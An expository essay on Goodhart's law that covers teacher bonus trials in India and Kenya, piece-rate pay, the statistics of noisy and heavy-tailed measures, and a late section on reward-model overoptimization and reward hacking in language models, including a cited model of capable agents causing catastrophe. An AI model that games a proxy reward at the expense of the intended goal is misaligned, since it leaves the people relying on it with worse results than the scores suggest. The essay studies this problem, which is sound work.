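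Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that pupils did better in the unrewarded subjects because they had improved in mathematics and especially language, and that the schools did nothing different in those subjects. They estimated how far each pupil's mathematics and language scores exceeded what her earlier scores and background predicted. After two years, an extra standard deviation in language went with about 0.40 more in science, and one in mathematics with about 0.23 more. Once they allowed for both scores, pupils in bonus schools no longer did better in the unrewarded subjects, with remaining differences of −0.05 in science and 0.01 in social studies.

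A rough calculation gives a similar answer for science. Multiplying the gains in the rewarded subjects by these coefficients gives

0.27 × 0.23 + 0.17 × 0.40 = 0.13,

close to the actual gain of 0.11.

But a shared cause could produce the same pattern. Suppose only effort affects scores, and each unit of effort, whether the teacher's or the pupil's, raises language by 1 and science by 0.6. Across pupils, science then rises by 0.6 for each unit of language, although reading does nothing for science. A bonus that raises effort by 0.2 raises language by 0.2 and science by 0.12, as the correlation predicts. Controlling for language scores would therefore remove the bonus's entire effect on science, even though that effect came from effort.

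The coefficients probably also overstate the effect of reading and arithmetic on science, because diligent pupils tend to do well in all three. If the true effects were half as large, they would explain about 0.065 of the 0.11 gain and leave about 0.045 for better teaching.

The five-year results give another reason for doubt. With the same coefficients, gains of 0.54 in mathematics and 0.35 in language predict a gain of about 0.26 in science, half of the 0.52 that Muralidharan reports. Teachers working harder or teaching better could explain the rest, but so could benefits from reading that accumulated over the five years.

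In the second year, science was more closely related to language than to mathematics, as one would expect if pupils needed to read well to follow the lessons. But in the first year, the two relationships were about equally strong. The data therefore don't show how much of the benefit each explanation accounts for, and both may have played a part.

These results do count against strong competition between the subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest a reason competition might be weak in India. In a national survey, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. A teacher with spare time can teach more mathematics without teaching less science, whereas one who already works as hard as she can would have to take time from something else.

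### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

A similar experiment in western Kenya gave less encouraging results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. In 1998 and 1999, a charity offered prizes to upper-grade teachers in half of the schools, chosen at random. Teachers won if their school scored high on the district exams or improved a lot. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21–43% of a month's salary.

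The prize formula gave absent pupils a mark of 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English, to discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out. By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exam.

The formula counted an absent pupil as having an average mark of about 13, while pupils who sat the exam averaged 38. A standard deviation was 12.2 marks, so getting one more pupil to sit the exam raised that pupil's score on the formula by about two standard deviations. Exam participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 0.14 standard deviations (0.07 × 2.06) to the average score. The dropout rate did not change, so the additional exam takers were pupils who would have been in school anyway.

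The rest of the gain came from better marks. Pupils in the programme did about 0.14 standard deviations better on the district exam, though this estimate was only marginally significant. On a separate English and mathematics exam unconnected to the prizes, the estimate was −0.02.

Part of the improvement in marks seems to have come from guessing. The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while on the separate exam in the second year pupils had to write most of the answers themselves. If a teacher persuades a pupil to guess on 20 one-mark questions she would otherwise leave blank, each with four options, the pupil gains five marks on average without learning anything.

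Glewwe and colleagues could look for this because the separate English exam included four fairly hard multiple-choice questions. Pupils in the programme were 3.6 percentage points more likely to answer these correctly, and 2.2 points more likely to answer the written questions correctly. The first gain was statistically significant, as was the difference between the two gains, but the second gain was not.

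Teachers also seem to have concentrated on the exam. Headmasters reported more preparation sessions in the programme schools, where the share of occasions on which schools offered them rose by 7.4 percentage points. Attendance, homework and teaching methods did not change significantly. Persuading pupils to sit the exam and guess is a measure-specific route (S), and probably took much less effort than improving a year's lessons.

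Still, the results don't rule out a benefit to learning. The 95% interval for the separate exam runs from about −0.14 to 0.11, which includes both a moderate loss and a small gain. The difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. In the first year, when both exams were multiple choice, the estimated effects were almost identical, at about 0.05.

It is also uncertain whether pupils kept their gains after the prizes ended. *Teacher incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the study, concluded that they did not. The 2010 version found a smaller, statistically insignificant gain on the district exam the following year, but reported that the data are compatible with pupils having kept all of their gains or none.

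### Why the results may differ

The two experiments measured different spillovers. In Kenya, the unrewarded exam covered subjects that were also in the rewarded one, so it mainly tested whether pupils with higher marks knew more. In India, the unrewarded tests covered other subjects. If pupils learn little more in the rewarded subjects, as may have happened in Kenya, their reading and arithmetic won't improve enough to help much with science.

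The incentives differed too. Indian teachers earned a bonus for every percentage point above the threshold, while Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, which only 24 of the 50 won. The Kenyan prizes also depended on the whole school's results, as did India's less effective group bonus. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers may respond to a weak, shared incentive by raising the score in ways that take little effort, but to a strong, individual one by doing work that improves learning. This would differ from the simplest version of the cost model, in which stronger pressure raises A and S in proportion.

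They also suggest that some of the contrast may come from the tests. Practice at multiple-choice questions could have helped Indian pupils in science as well as in mathematics. Test technique would then be a shared cause of higher scores in all subjects, and the gains in science scores would overstate how much science pupils had learned. Test technique is unlikely to be the whole explanation in India, because mathematics scores also rose on questions that were not multiple choice.

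The teachers' accounts may be unreliable. In Kenya, 75% of teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no increase. The evidence that Indian teachers did more also comes from interviews. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils improved more when their teachers reported giving practice tests or holding classes outside school hours, which makes those reports more credible. The relation with extra homework was weaker and not statistically significant.

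Other countries provide fewer useful comparisons. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that bonuses did not improve pupils' learning in two randomized trials in the United States, in New York and Tennessee. Because the rewarded result did not improve, those trials can't show whether improving it helps or harms anything else.

In Israel, *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* followed pupils whose high-school teachers had worked under a bonus scheme. By the age of 28 to 30, they had completed a quarter of a year more university education. Their earnings were lower at first, when more of them were studying, but higher later. The paper attributes most of the benefit to better high-school results, including final exam results. According to Muralidharan and Sundararaman, earlier studies of Israeli bonuses used matching and other statistical comparisons instead of random assignment. The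 Israeli evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from the Indian experiment.

The Israeli pupils might have benefited without learning more. If better exam results get a pupil into university, the measure itself causes later education, however she obtained the marks. Glewwe and colleagues warn that when places are limited, such a gain comes at another pupil's expense. A bonus could then benefit the pupils in the experiment without benefiting pupils as a whole.

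### Paying workers by the piece

Outside schools, the unrewarded task is often doing the work well. The economist Peter Klein gives the example of a shop assistant on commission who sells a lot but leaves the shop in a mess. In *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (2012), he describes laboratory and field experiments by Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List that challenge the usual prediction that piece rates lower quality. They found that paying by the piece can produce both more and better work than a fixed wage.

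Their explanation is that workers don't know how well the employer can monitor them. An employer who pays by the piece must at least count the pieces, so workers infer that she is good at monitoring in general and take more care.

Suppose careless work saves a worker effort worth $2 a day, but she loses $10 in future pay if the employer notices. Carelessness is worthwhile only if the chance of being noticed is below 20%. If she thinks the chance is 10% under a fixed wage and 30% under piece rates, piece rates make her more careful. In this example, the pay scheme directly improves quality, whether or not she produces more. The improvement might fade if she worked there long enough to learn that nobody checks.

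In a discussion below Klein's article, the economist Roger Koppl questioned how far this challenges the standard theory. He argued that if only employers who can monitor quality cheaply choose piece rates, those employers never had the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, which arises when quality is hard to measure. Klein replied that multitasking problems can also arise from other differences between tasks. The experiments are still useful to an employer because they show that how she pays people can change what they believe about her.

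Another commenter, Russ Coff, pointed out that a clean shop may attract more customers, so commissions could encourage cleaning as well as selling. Klein answered that one assistant's cleaning may do little for her own commission. Suppose tidying the shop brings in an extra $100 of sales, commission is 10%, and tidying takes $2 worth of effort. An assistant who works alone earns $10 for it and will probably tidy up. If ten assistants share the new customers equally, she earns only $1 and probably won't. Cleanliness raises sales in both cases, but when the customers are shared, the assistant who cleans receives too little of the benefit.

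A field experiment in Chinese factories did find the loss of quality that the standard theory predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study of 126 workers, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) offered a bonus for quantity. Among workers on a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Among those already on piece rates, it increased quantity only slightly and did not affect quality.

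The second result is weaker evidence that piece rates don't harm quality than it may seem. Workers already on piece rates had a reason to favour quantity before the experiment began, so they may have had little effort left to shift away from quality. If so, the experiment shows only what happens when an employer adds a bonus to an existing incentive. To learn how piece rates themselves affect quality, the employer would need to compare them with a flat wage.

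## What noise and extreme scores do to each structure

The bonuses in these experiments were modest, and most scores stayed within the usual range. A developer who picks the best of 60,000 answers, or trains a model against one score for weeks, optimizes much harder. High scores contain more luck and error than ordinary ones, which causes regressional Goodhart. They may also come from situations where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds, which is extremal Goodhart.

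### How noise shrinks the gain

Suppose M = G + D, where D is everything in the score apart from the goal, such as luck or an examiner's mistakes. G and D both average zero. G has a variance of a, D has a variance of b, and their covariance is c. If G and D are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, a candidate with a score of M has an expected goal of

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × M.

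The numerator is the covariance of G and M, and the denominator is the variance of M. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the average goal among everyone above a high threshold grows as the same factor times the threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor depends on c as follows:

| Covariance of goal and error, c | Factor | Mean goal in the top 1% by M |
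|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (examiners underrate strong candidates) | 0.78 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.18 |
| 0.3 (examiners overrate strong candidates) | 0.62 | 2.39 |

The last two columns show opposite effects. If examiners overrate strong candidates, a given score indicates less ability, but the top 1% of scorers are more reliably the best candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a positive covariance as bad for the goal, which is true when the pass mark is fixed but not when the number of places is fixed.

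The gain keeps its sign if a + c is positive. Since c can't be lower than −√(ab), this always holds when the error varies less than the goal, which is the condition Majka and El-Mhamdi state. If the error varies more, the gain can reverse. Suppose a charity scores grant applications, and the weakest projects hire the best writers. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so the charity would do better picking at random.

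The same reasoning applies to an unmeasured quality. When M = A + S and Q = A + T, the expected Q is Var(A)/(Var(A) + Var(S)) times M, or half of M with the earlier numbers. More noise in S reduces the benefit to Q but never makes it negative. If the variance of S rises from 0.5 to 2, for example, the factor falls to 0.2, and the mean Q of the top 1% falls from 1.33 to 0.84.

Harm requires competition between S and T, rather than noise. For example, pupils who spend their evenings memorizing answers may read less. If A has a variance of 0.5, S and T each have a variance of 1, and the covariance of S and T is −0.8, the factor is (0.5 − 0.8)/1.5 = −0.2.

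### Why a correlation can vanish while the goal keeps rising

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, stricter selection has these effects:

| Group | Mean goal | Correlation of M and G within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.82 |
| Top 1% by M | 2.18 | 0.40 |
| Top one in a million by M | 4.04 | 0.26 |

The correlation falls among top scorers because their scores are similar. The standard deviation of M is 1.22 among everyone, 0.38 in the top 1% and 0.23 in the top one in a million. But among people with the same M, G has a standard deviation of 0.58 however high M is. It is therefore hard to tell from M which of the top scorers is best, although as a group they are far better than average.

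Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, and it is one of four outcomes they define by what happens as selection on M gets stricter without limit:

- No Goodhart effect: M and G stay positively correlated among high scorers, and the average goal approaches its highest possible value.
- Benign: the correlation approaches zero, but the average goal still approaches its highest possible value.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its highest possible value.
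- Strong: the average goal approaches its lowest possible value.

A weaker correlation among top performers, like the weakening general factor among language models, is therefore compatible with steady progress. Distinguishing a benign outcome from a weak or strong one requires looking at the level of the goal.

### Errors with heavy tails

These calculations assume that errors follow a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height has a light tail, so two strangers whose heights add up to 4.2 metres are probably both tall.

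Suppose half of all candidates are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0), and that the error doesn't depend on G. A good candidate reaches a threshold of m if her error is at least m − 1, and a poor one if her error is at least m. The table shows how many times more likely a good candidate is to pass than a poor one.

| Threshold | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ |
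|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 7 trillion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With normal errors, almost everyone who passes a strict threshold is a good candidate. With exponential errors, 73% of those who pass are good, however strict the threshold. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, raising the threshold lowers the share of good candidates from 89% to 63% and then to 53%, barely better than picking at random.

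*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found similar patterns for goals that vary continuously. With a power-law error and a goal between 0 and 1, the goal's average value first rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply back to what it was before any selection.

They also found that M and G can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. In the power-law column, errors of at least x average 1.5x. Poor candidates who pass a threshold of 6 have errors of at least 6, so their scores average 9. Good candidates need errors of only 5, so their scores average 1 + 7.5 = 8.5. Among those who pass, the higher scorers are slightly more likely to be poor.

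From this case of heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that choosing fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. With normal errors, the top 1% are better on average than the top 14%, even at a correlation of 0.5. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, strict selection works extremely well, because the highest scores come mostly from extraordinary candidates.

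Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's average returns to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average rises without limit.

A measure-specific route can also give scores a heavy tail. Suppose a few applicants find a leaked answer key that adds far more to their scores than ability could. Moderately strict selection favours able applicants, but selecting only the very highest scorers picks those with the key, whose unmeasured qualities are about average.

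### When the error depends on the goal

An independent error can remove the whole gain, but it can't make the chosen candidates worse than average, because better candidates always need less luck to pass. The gain can reverse when the size of the error depends on the goal. For example, a failing company has more to hide than a healthy one, so the most impressive accounts may come from failing companies.

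Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case like this, in which the goal is never negative and errors are large and heavy-tailed when the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls toward zero. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling an already high threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter if the chance that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x², and to about an eighth if it falls as 1/x³.

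El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse example. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so M looks like an unbiased measure. But the error's tail is heavier when the goal is lower, and the average goal among those selected falls without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens however small the error's variance is, even if it is 1% of the goal's variance and M and G correlate at 0.995 in the whole population.

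Dependence between the error and the goal can also limit the gain, even without a heavy tail. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the goal G follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless G is between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always come from candidates in that range with large errors. As the score rises, their average G should approach 1, because candidates near the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues state that the average approaches zero. Under either limit, selection can't raise the average indefinitely, whereas it could if the error were independent of G.

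### The edge of what is possible

Extremal Goodhart can occur even when the measure contains no error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which two quantities follow correlated bell curves, but only points within a certain distance of the centre can exist. Suppose M and G each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8, and no point can lie more than 5 units from the centre. The limit excludes so few points that it barely changes the correlation.

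Choosing the candidate with the highest M from larger and larger samples works well at first. The expected value of the goal, G, is about 0.8M, so it reaches 2.4 when M is 3. As M rises further, the limit starts to matter more than the correlation, because G can't exceed √(25 − M²). Expected G peaks at about 2.7, when M is about 3.7, and then falls. At M = 4.9, G is at most 1, and at M = 5 it must be zero. Only about one candidate in 20,000 has an M above 3.7, so the decline wouldn't show up in a sample of ordinary size.

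If no limit existed, regressional Goodhart would still make G rise more slowly than M, but G would never turn down.

In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the measure differs from the goal for a less artificial reason. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what she has already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for her satisfaction, but the measure assumes her tastes shift more slowly than they do. Across possible algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 algorithms, the highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real platforms.

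### Using up spare capacity

A limit on resources can turn a benign spillover into a harmful one. Suppose a student has up to 10 hours a week for practice and her school tests only mathematics. She spends x hours on mathematics and y on physics, so x + y is at most 10. An hour of mathematics also helps her physics, half as much as an hour of physics would:

M = x

Q = y + 0.5x

She starts with x = 2 and y = 4, which leaves four hours idle. If the school pushes her to raise M, she can use the idle hours first:

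| Stage | Mathematics, x | Physics practice, y | Physics skill, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| No idle hours left | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Only mathematics | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Until x reaches 6, each extra hour of mathematics raises Q by 0.5. After that, each extra hour also takes an hour from physics, so Q falls by 0.5. A researcher who studied only the first four extra hours would conclude that the two subjects help each other. If she started with no idle hours, at x = 2 and y = 8, she would see Q fall from the first extra hour.

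The reversal happens because an hour of mathematics helps physics less than an hour of physics practice does. If an hour of mathematics raised Q by 1.5, Q would rise from 7 to 13 while the idle hours lasted and then to 15. So running out of spare capacity always shrinks the benefit but doesn't always reverse it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, explains the same idea geometrically. The possible behaviours of a simple learning agent form a shape with flat faces and corners, with one dimension for each combination of situation and action. The proxy reward and the true reward each correspond to a direction in this space. If the agent starts inside the shape and the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face. If its new direction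 is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls.

For the student, M has direction (1, 0) and Q has direction (0.5, 1), where the first number is for mathematics and the second is for physics. The inner product of the two directions is 0.5, so Q rises at first. Once the hours run out, she can gain in mathematics only by giving up physics, which means moving along (1, −1). The inner product of that direction with (0.5, 1) is −0.5, so Q falls.

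Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. That share partly reflects their choice of proxies, which mixed the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. But the results show that a fall isn't inevitable when the measure is imperfect.

They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. For instance, the student should stop at x = 6. But if she always stopped when her idle hours ran out, she would miss the gain from 13 to 15 in the other version.

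### The reward-model curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of this pattern in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, who used GPT-3-generation models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score (M) and tracked the large model's score (G).

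They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and averages this over the answers that the optimized model gives. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d).

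The constants α and β differ between the two methods. G rises from zero, peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, where G is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches d² = 6.25 at about n = 1,400.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. More training data and larger reward models each improved G and reduced the damage from overoptimization.

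They associate α with regressional Goodhart and β mostly with extremal Goodhart. If the reward model's only fault were an independent, normally distributed error, G would always rise with M. Since G fell, they suspect that optimization produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, but not beyond a certain length.

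A heavy-tailed error could also remove the gain, so Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore suspect that the reward model's errors depend on quality, so that answers with large positive errors tend to be bad. They didn't test OpenAI's reward models, which might have heavier tails.

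### What later work has changed

Developers often penalize KL divergence during training so that a model doesn't move too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is originally 1/x³, and training raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If training instead raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Almost every answer stays the same, so performance on the goal hardly changes even though the average score rises greatly.

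*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to answers that become far more likely. One version averages the squared ratio of new to old probability over the original model's answers, then takes the logarithm. In the example, it rises from about 11.5 to 18.4 as the KL divergence shrinks, so a limit on it would rule out both changes. Best-of-n sampling has a built-in limit, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

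The 2022 curves left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in the true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pN))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, N the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pN), the data can't support any further gain. If p is 1, going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises the largest gain the data can support by only about 38%.

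The experiments tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain grew roughly as the square root of log N, which explained about 95–99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to N fitted far worse. The experiments didn't cover human preferences or models trained by reinforcement learning.

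Other work questions whether the rise and fall is inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it never hurts. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. They claim that, for best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward can change direction at most once.

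That claim is too strong. Suppose a reward model ranks answers, and the correct ones are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-n picks a correct answer is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 40% for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 50 and 99% for n = 5,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. A developer who sees the true reward fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, although few would want to rely on it rising again.

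Newer experiments have found the rise and fall when the goal is a correct answer instead of another model's approval. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers. Accuracy kept rising when the method penalized unfamiliar answers, which supports the idea that reward models fail on text unlike their training data. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) found a similar decline on harder exam questions with at most 48 answers to choose from, so the turning point can evidently come much sooner than in the example with n = 1,400.

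*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical result about much more capable agents. In its model, optimizing an imperfect reward to a limited degree can improve on the present situation, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law. But a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. This resembles Russell's argument about omitted variables, but adds that the same reward can be useful when the agent's abilities are limited.

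### Noise and extremes in the three structures

When a shared cause links M and Q, noise makes the benefit to Q smaller but doesn't reverse it. At extreme scores, the shared cause may reach a limit while the cause that affects only M can keep growing. Suppose the pupil who chooses between study (A) and leaked answers (S) has k_A = k_S = 1, and A can't exceed 1 because the syllabus is short. With p = 1 she chooses A = 1 and S = 1, and with p = 4 she chooses A = 1 and S = 4. Her mark rises from 2 to 5, but her results in other subjects don't improve. They get worse only if the extra S takes something away from those subjects.

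If M is a cause of G, noise in the readings affects whom people select and what they conclude, but not the effect of changing M. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to patients whose blood pressure reads 30 points above average, and a third of the variance in readings is error. Their true excess averages 20 points, so their next readings will probably be 10 points lower even if the drug does nothing. If the drug does lower their pressure by 10 points, they benefit as much as they would if the readings were perfect. Extreme scores are more dangerous here, because a cause can be helpful only within a range. Blood pressure that is too high damages arteries, but lowering it too far makes people faint.

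When qualities help each other, noise can hide the benefit. Suppose repairs let the delivery firm carry 1% more parcels, but the daily number varies by 10% for other reasons. The firm would need to compare about 1,600 days with repairs and 1,600 without to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and it might cut the repairs long before then. Pushing M to an extreme uses up spare capacity, and the two qualities then compete, as the student's mathematics and physics do. Q falls to the level where any more of it would take more from M than it adds, as happens with the platform and its users' well-being. The student's physics practice falls to zero because it does nothing for her mathematics.

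## How to find out which structure is at work

A shared cause, a measure that affects the quality, and qualities that help each other can all produce the same correlation between M and Q. Psychologists, for example, still disagree after more than a century about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman explained the correlation between mental tests by a shared cause, general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that the tests correlate because they overlap. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his theory that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, which he called bonds. Suppose two tests each use ten processes and have five in common, and all the processes vary independently and by the same amount. The two scores then correlate at 5/10 = 0.5, even though no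 general ability exists.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out uncorrelated in a small child and then help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

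dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, such as vocabulary, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it grows. aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help. The first term makes growth slow at first, then fast, then slow again as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. In the second term, wᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

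xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability therefore ends at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They first tested Spearman's explanation by giving the abilities limits that correlated at 0.5 and not letting the abilities help each other. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5. They then used uncorrelated limits and set every w to 0.05, so that the abilities helped each other, and the final abilities again correlated at about 0.5. A single general factor fitted both sets of scores well, but in the second set one person's high scores might come from an exceptional memory and another's from a talent for language.

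More data may not show whether abilities help each other (mutualism) or all depend on a general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that if all abilities help each other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same covariances as a general factor that affects all tests equally. Less regular versions of mutualism can leave a distinctive pattern. For instance, if each ability helps only the next one in a circle, no factor model is equivalent.

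Critics of Thomson's theory object that brain damage sometimes impairs one narrow skill, whereas damage to overlapping processes should impair several. The 2017 paper questions whether the evidence behind such objections is robust, and suggests that all three explanations may be partly right. It seems nearly impossible to write a test that draws on only one ability, so some overlap is likely.

### What should happen when someone trains one ability

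The explanations predict different results when someone trains a single ability. Suppose lessons improve a child's vocabulary. If a general ability causes all the scores, her other scores should rise only if the lessons improved that general ability, and the scores that depend on it most should rise most. If the tests use overlapping processes, her scores should rise on the tests that use the processes she practised. If abilities help each other, every ability that vocabulary helps should improve.

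The gains under mutualism could be surprisingly small. In the simulation with 16 abilities, let y be the rise in each of the other 15 when vocabulary rises by 1. Each gets 0.05 directly from vocabulary and 0.05y from each of the remaining 14, so

y = 0.05 + 14 × 0.05y,

which gives y = 0.17. Although the abilities correlate at 0.5, improving one by a standard deviation improves each of the others by only a sixth of a standard deviation. A trial would need about 560 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size on one test. Small trials that find no transfer are therefore weak evidence against mutualism.

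Timing also matters. Final levels depend only on K and w, so a course that raises vocabulary without changing its limit would affect vocabulary and everything else only temporarily. Abilities may help each other only while they are developing. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that mental speed could help a child learn to reason even if it contributes little to an adult's reasoning.

They also warn against choosing what to train by its correlation with general ability. In one simulation, an ability that strongly influenced all the others had the highest correlation with the general factor. When they reversed the direction of every influence, so that the others strongly influenced this ability, it still had the highest correlation. Training this ability should help the others much more in the first case than in the second.

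### Does schooling raise general ability?

Schooling is the largest intervention on mental abilities yet studied. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. Data on more than 100,000 men suggest that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points (about a quarter of a standard deviation). Studies that adjusted for childhood ability found gains of 2.7 to 3.5 points per extra year.

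An IQ score combines the results of many tests, so it can rise without any change in general ability. Ritchie and colleagues studied this in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared three models of how schooling affected the later scores, all allowing for ability at 11. A lower Akaike information criterion (AIC) means a model has a better balance of fit to the data and simplicity.

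| How schooling affects later scores | AIC |
|---|---|
| Only through general ability | 53,515 |
| Through general ability, plus two tests directly | 53,506 |
| Only through seven tests directly | 53,496 |

The model in which schooling had no effect on general ability did best. An extra standard deviation of schooling, a little over a year, was associated with scores 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test of remembering stories and 0.06 to 0.12 higher on six other tests. There was no detectable difference on three tests of holding positions, digits or letters in mind.

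The margin is clear, but all three models fit the data well, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. Tested alone, the general-ability model would have seemed successful, with an effect of 0.15 on general ability. This is a reason to be cautious about studies like *Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education*, which found that education still accounted for 3.6% of the variation in older people's general factor after adjustment for earlier IQ. Schooling that improved several separate skills would also raise a general factor computed from them.

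Ritchie and colleagues also note limits to their study. Nobody assigned the Scots to more or less schooling, they took only one test as children, and sixty years of work and ageing came between school and the later tests. Learning to read might also have had general effects before age 11.

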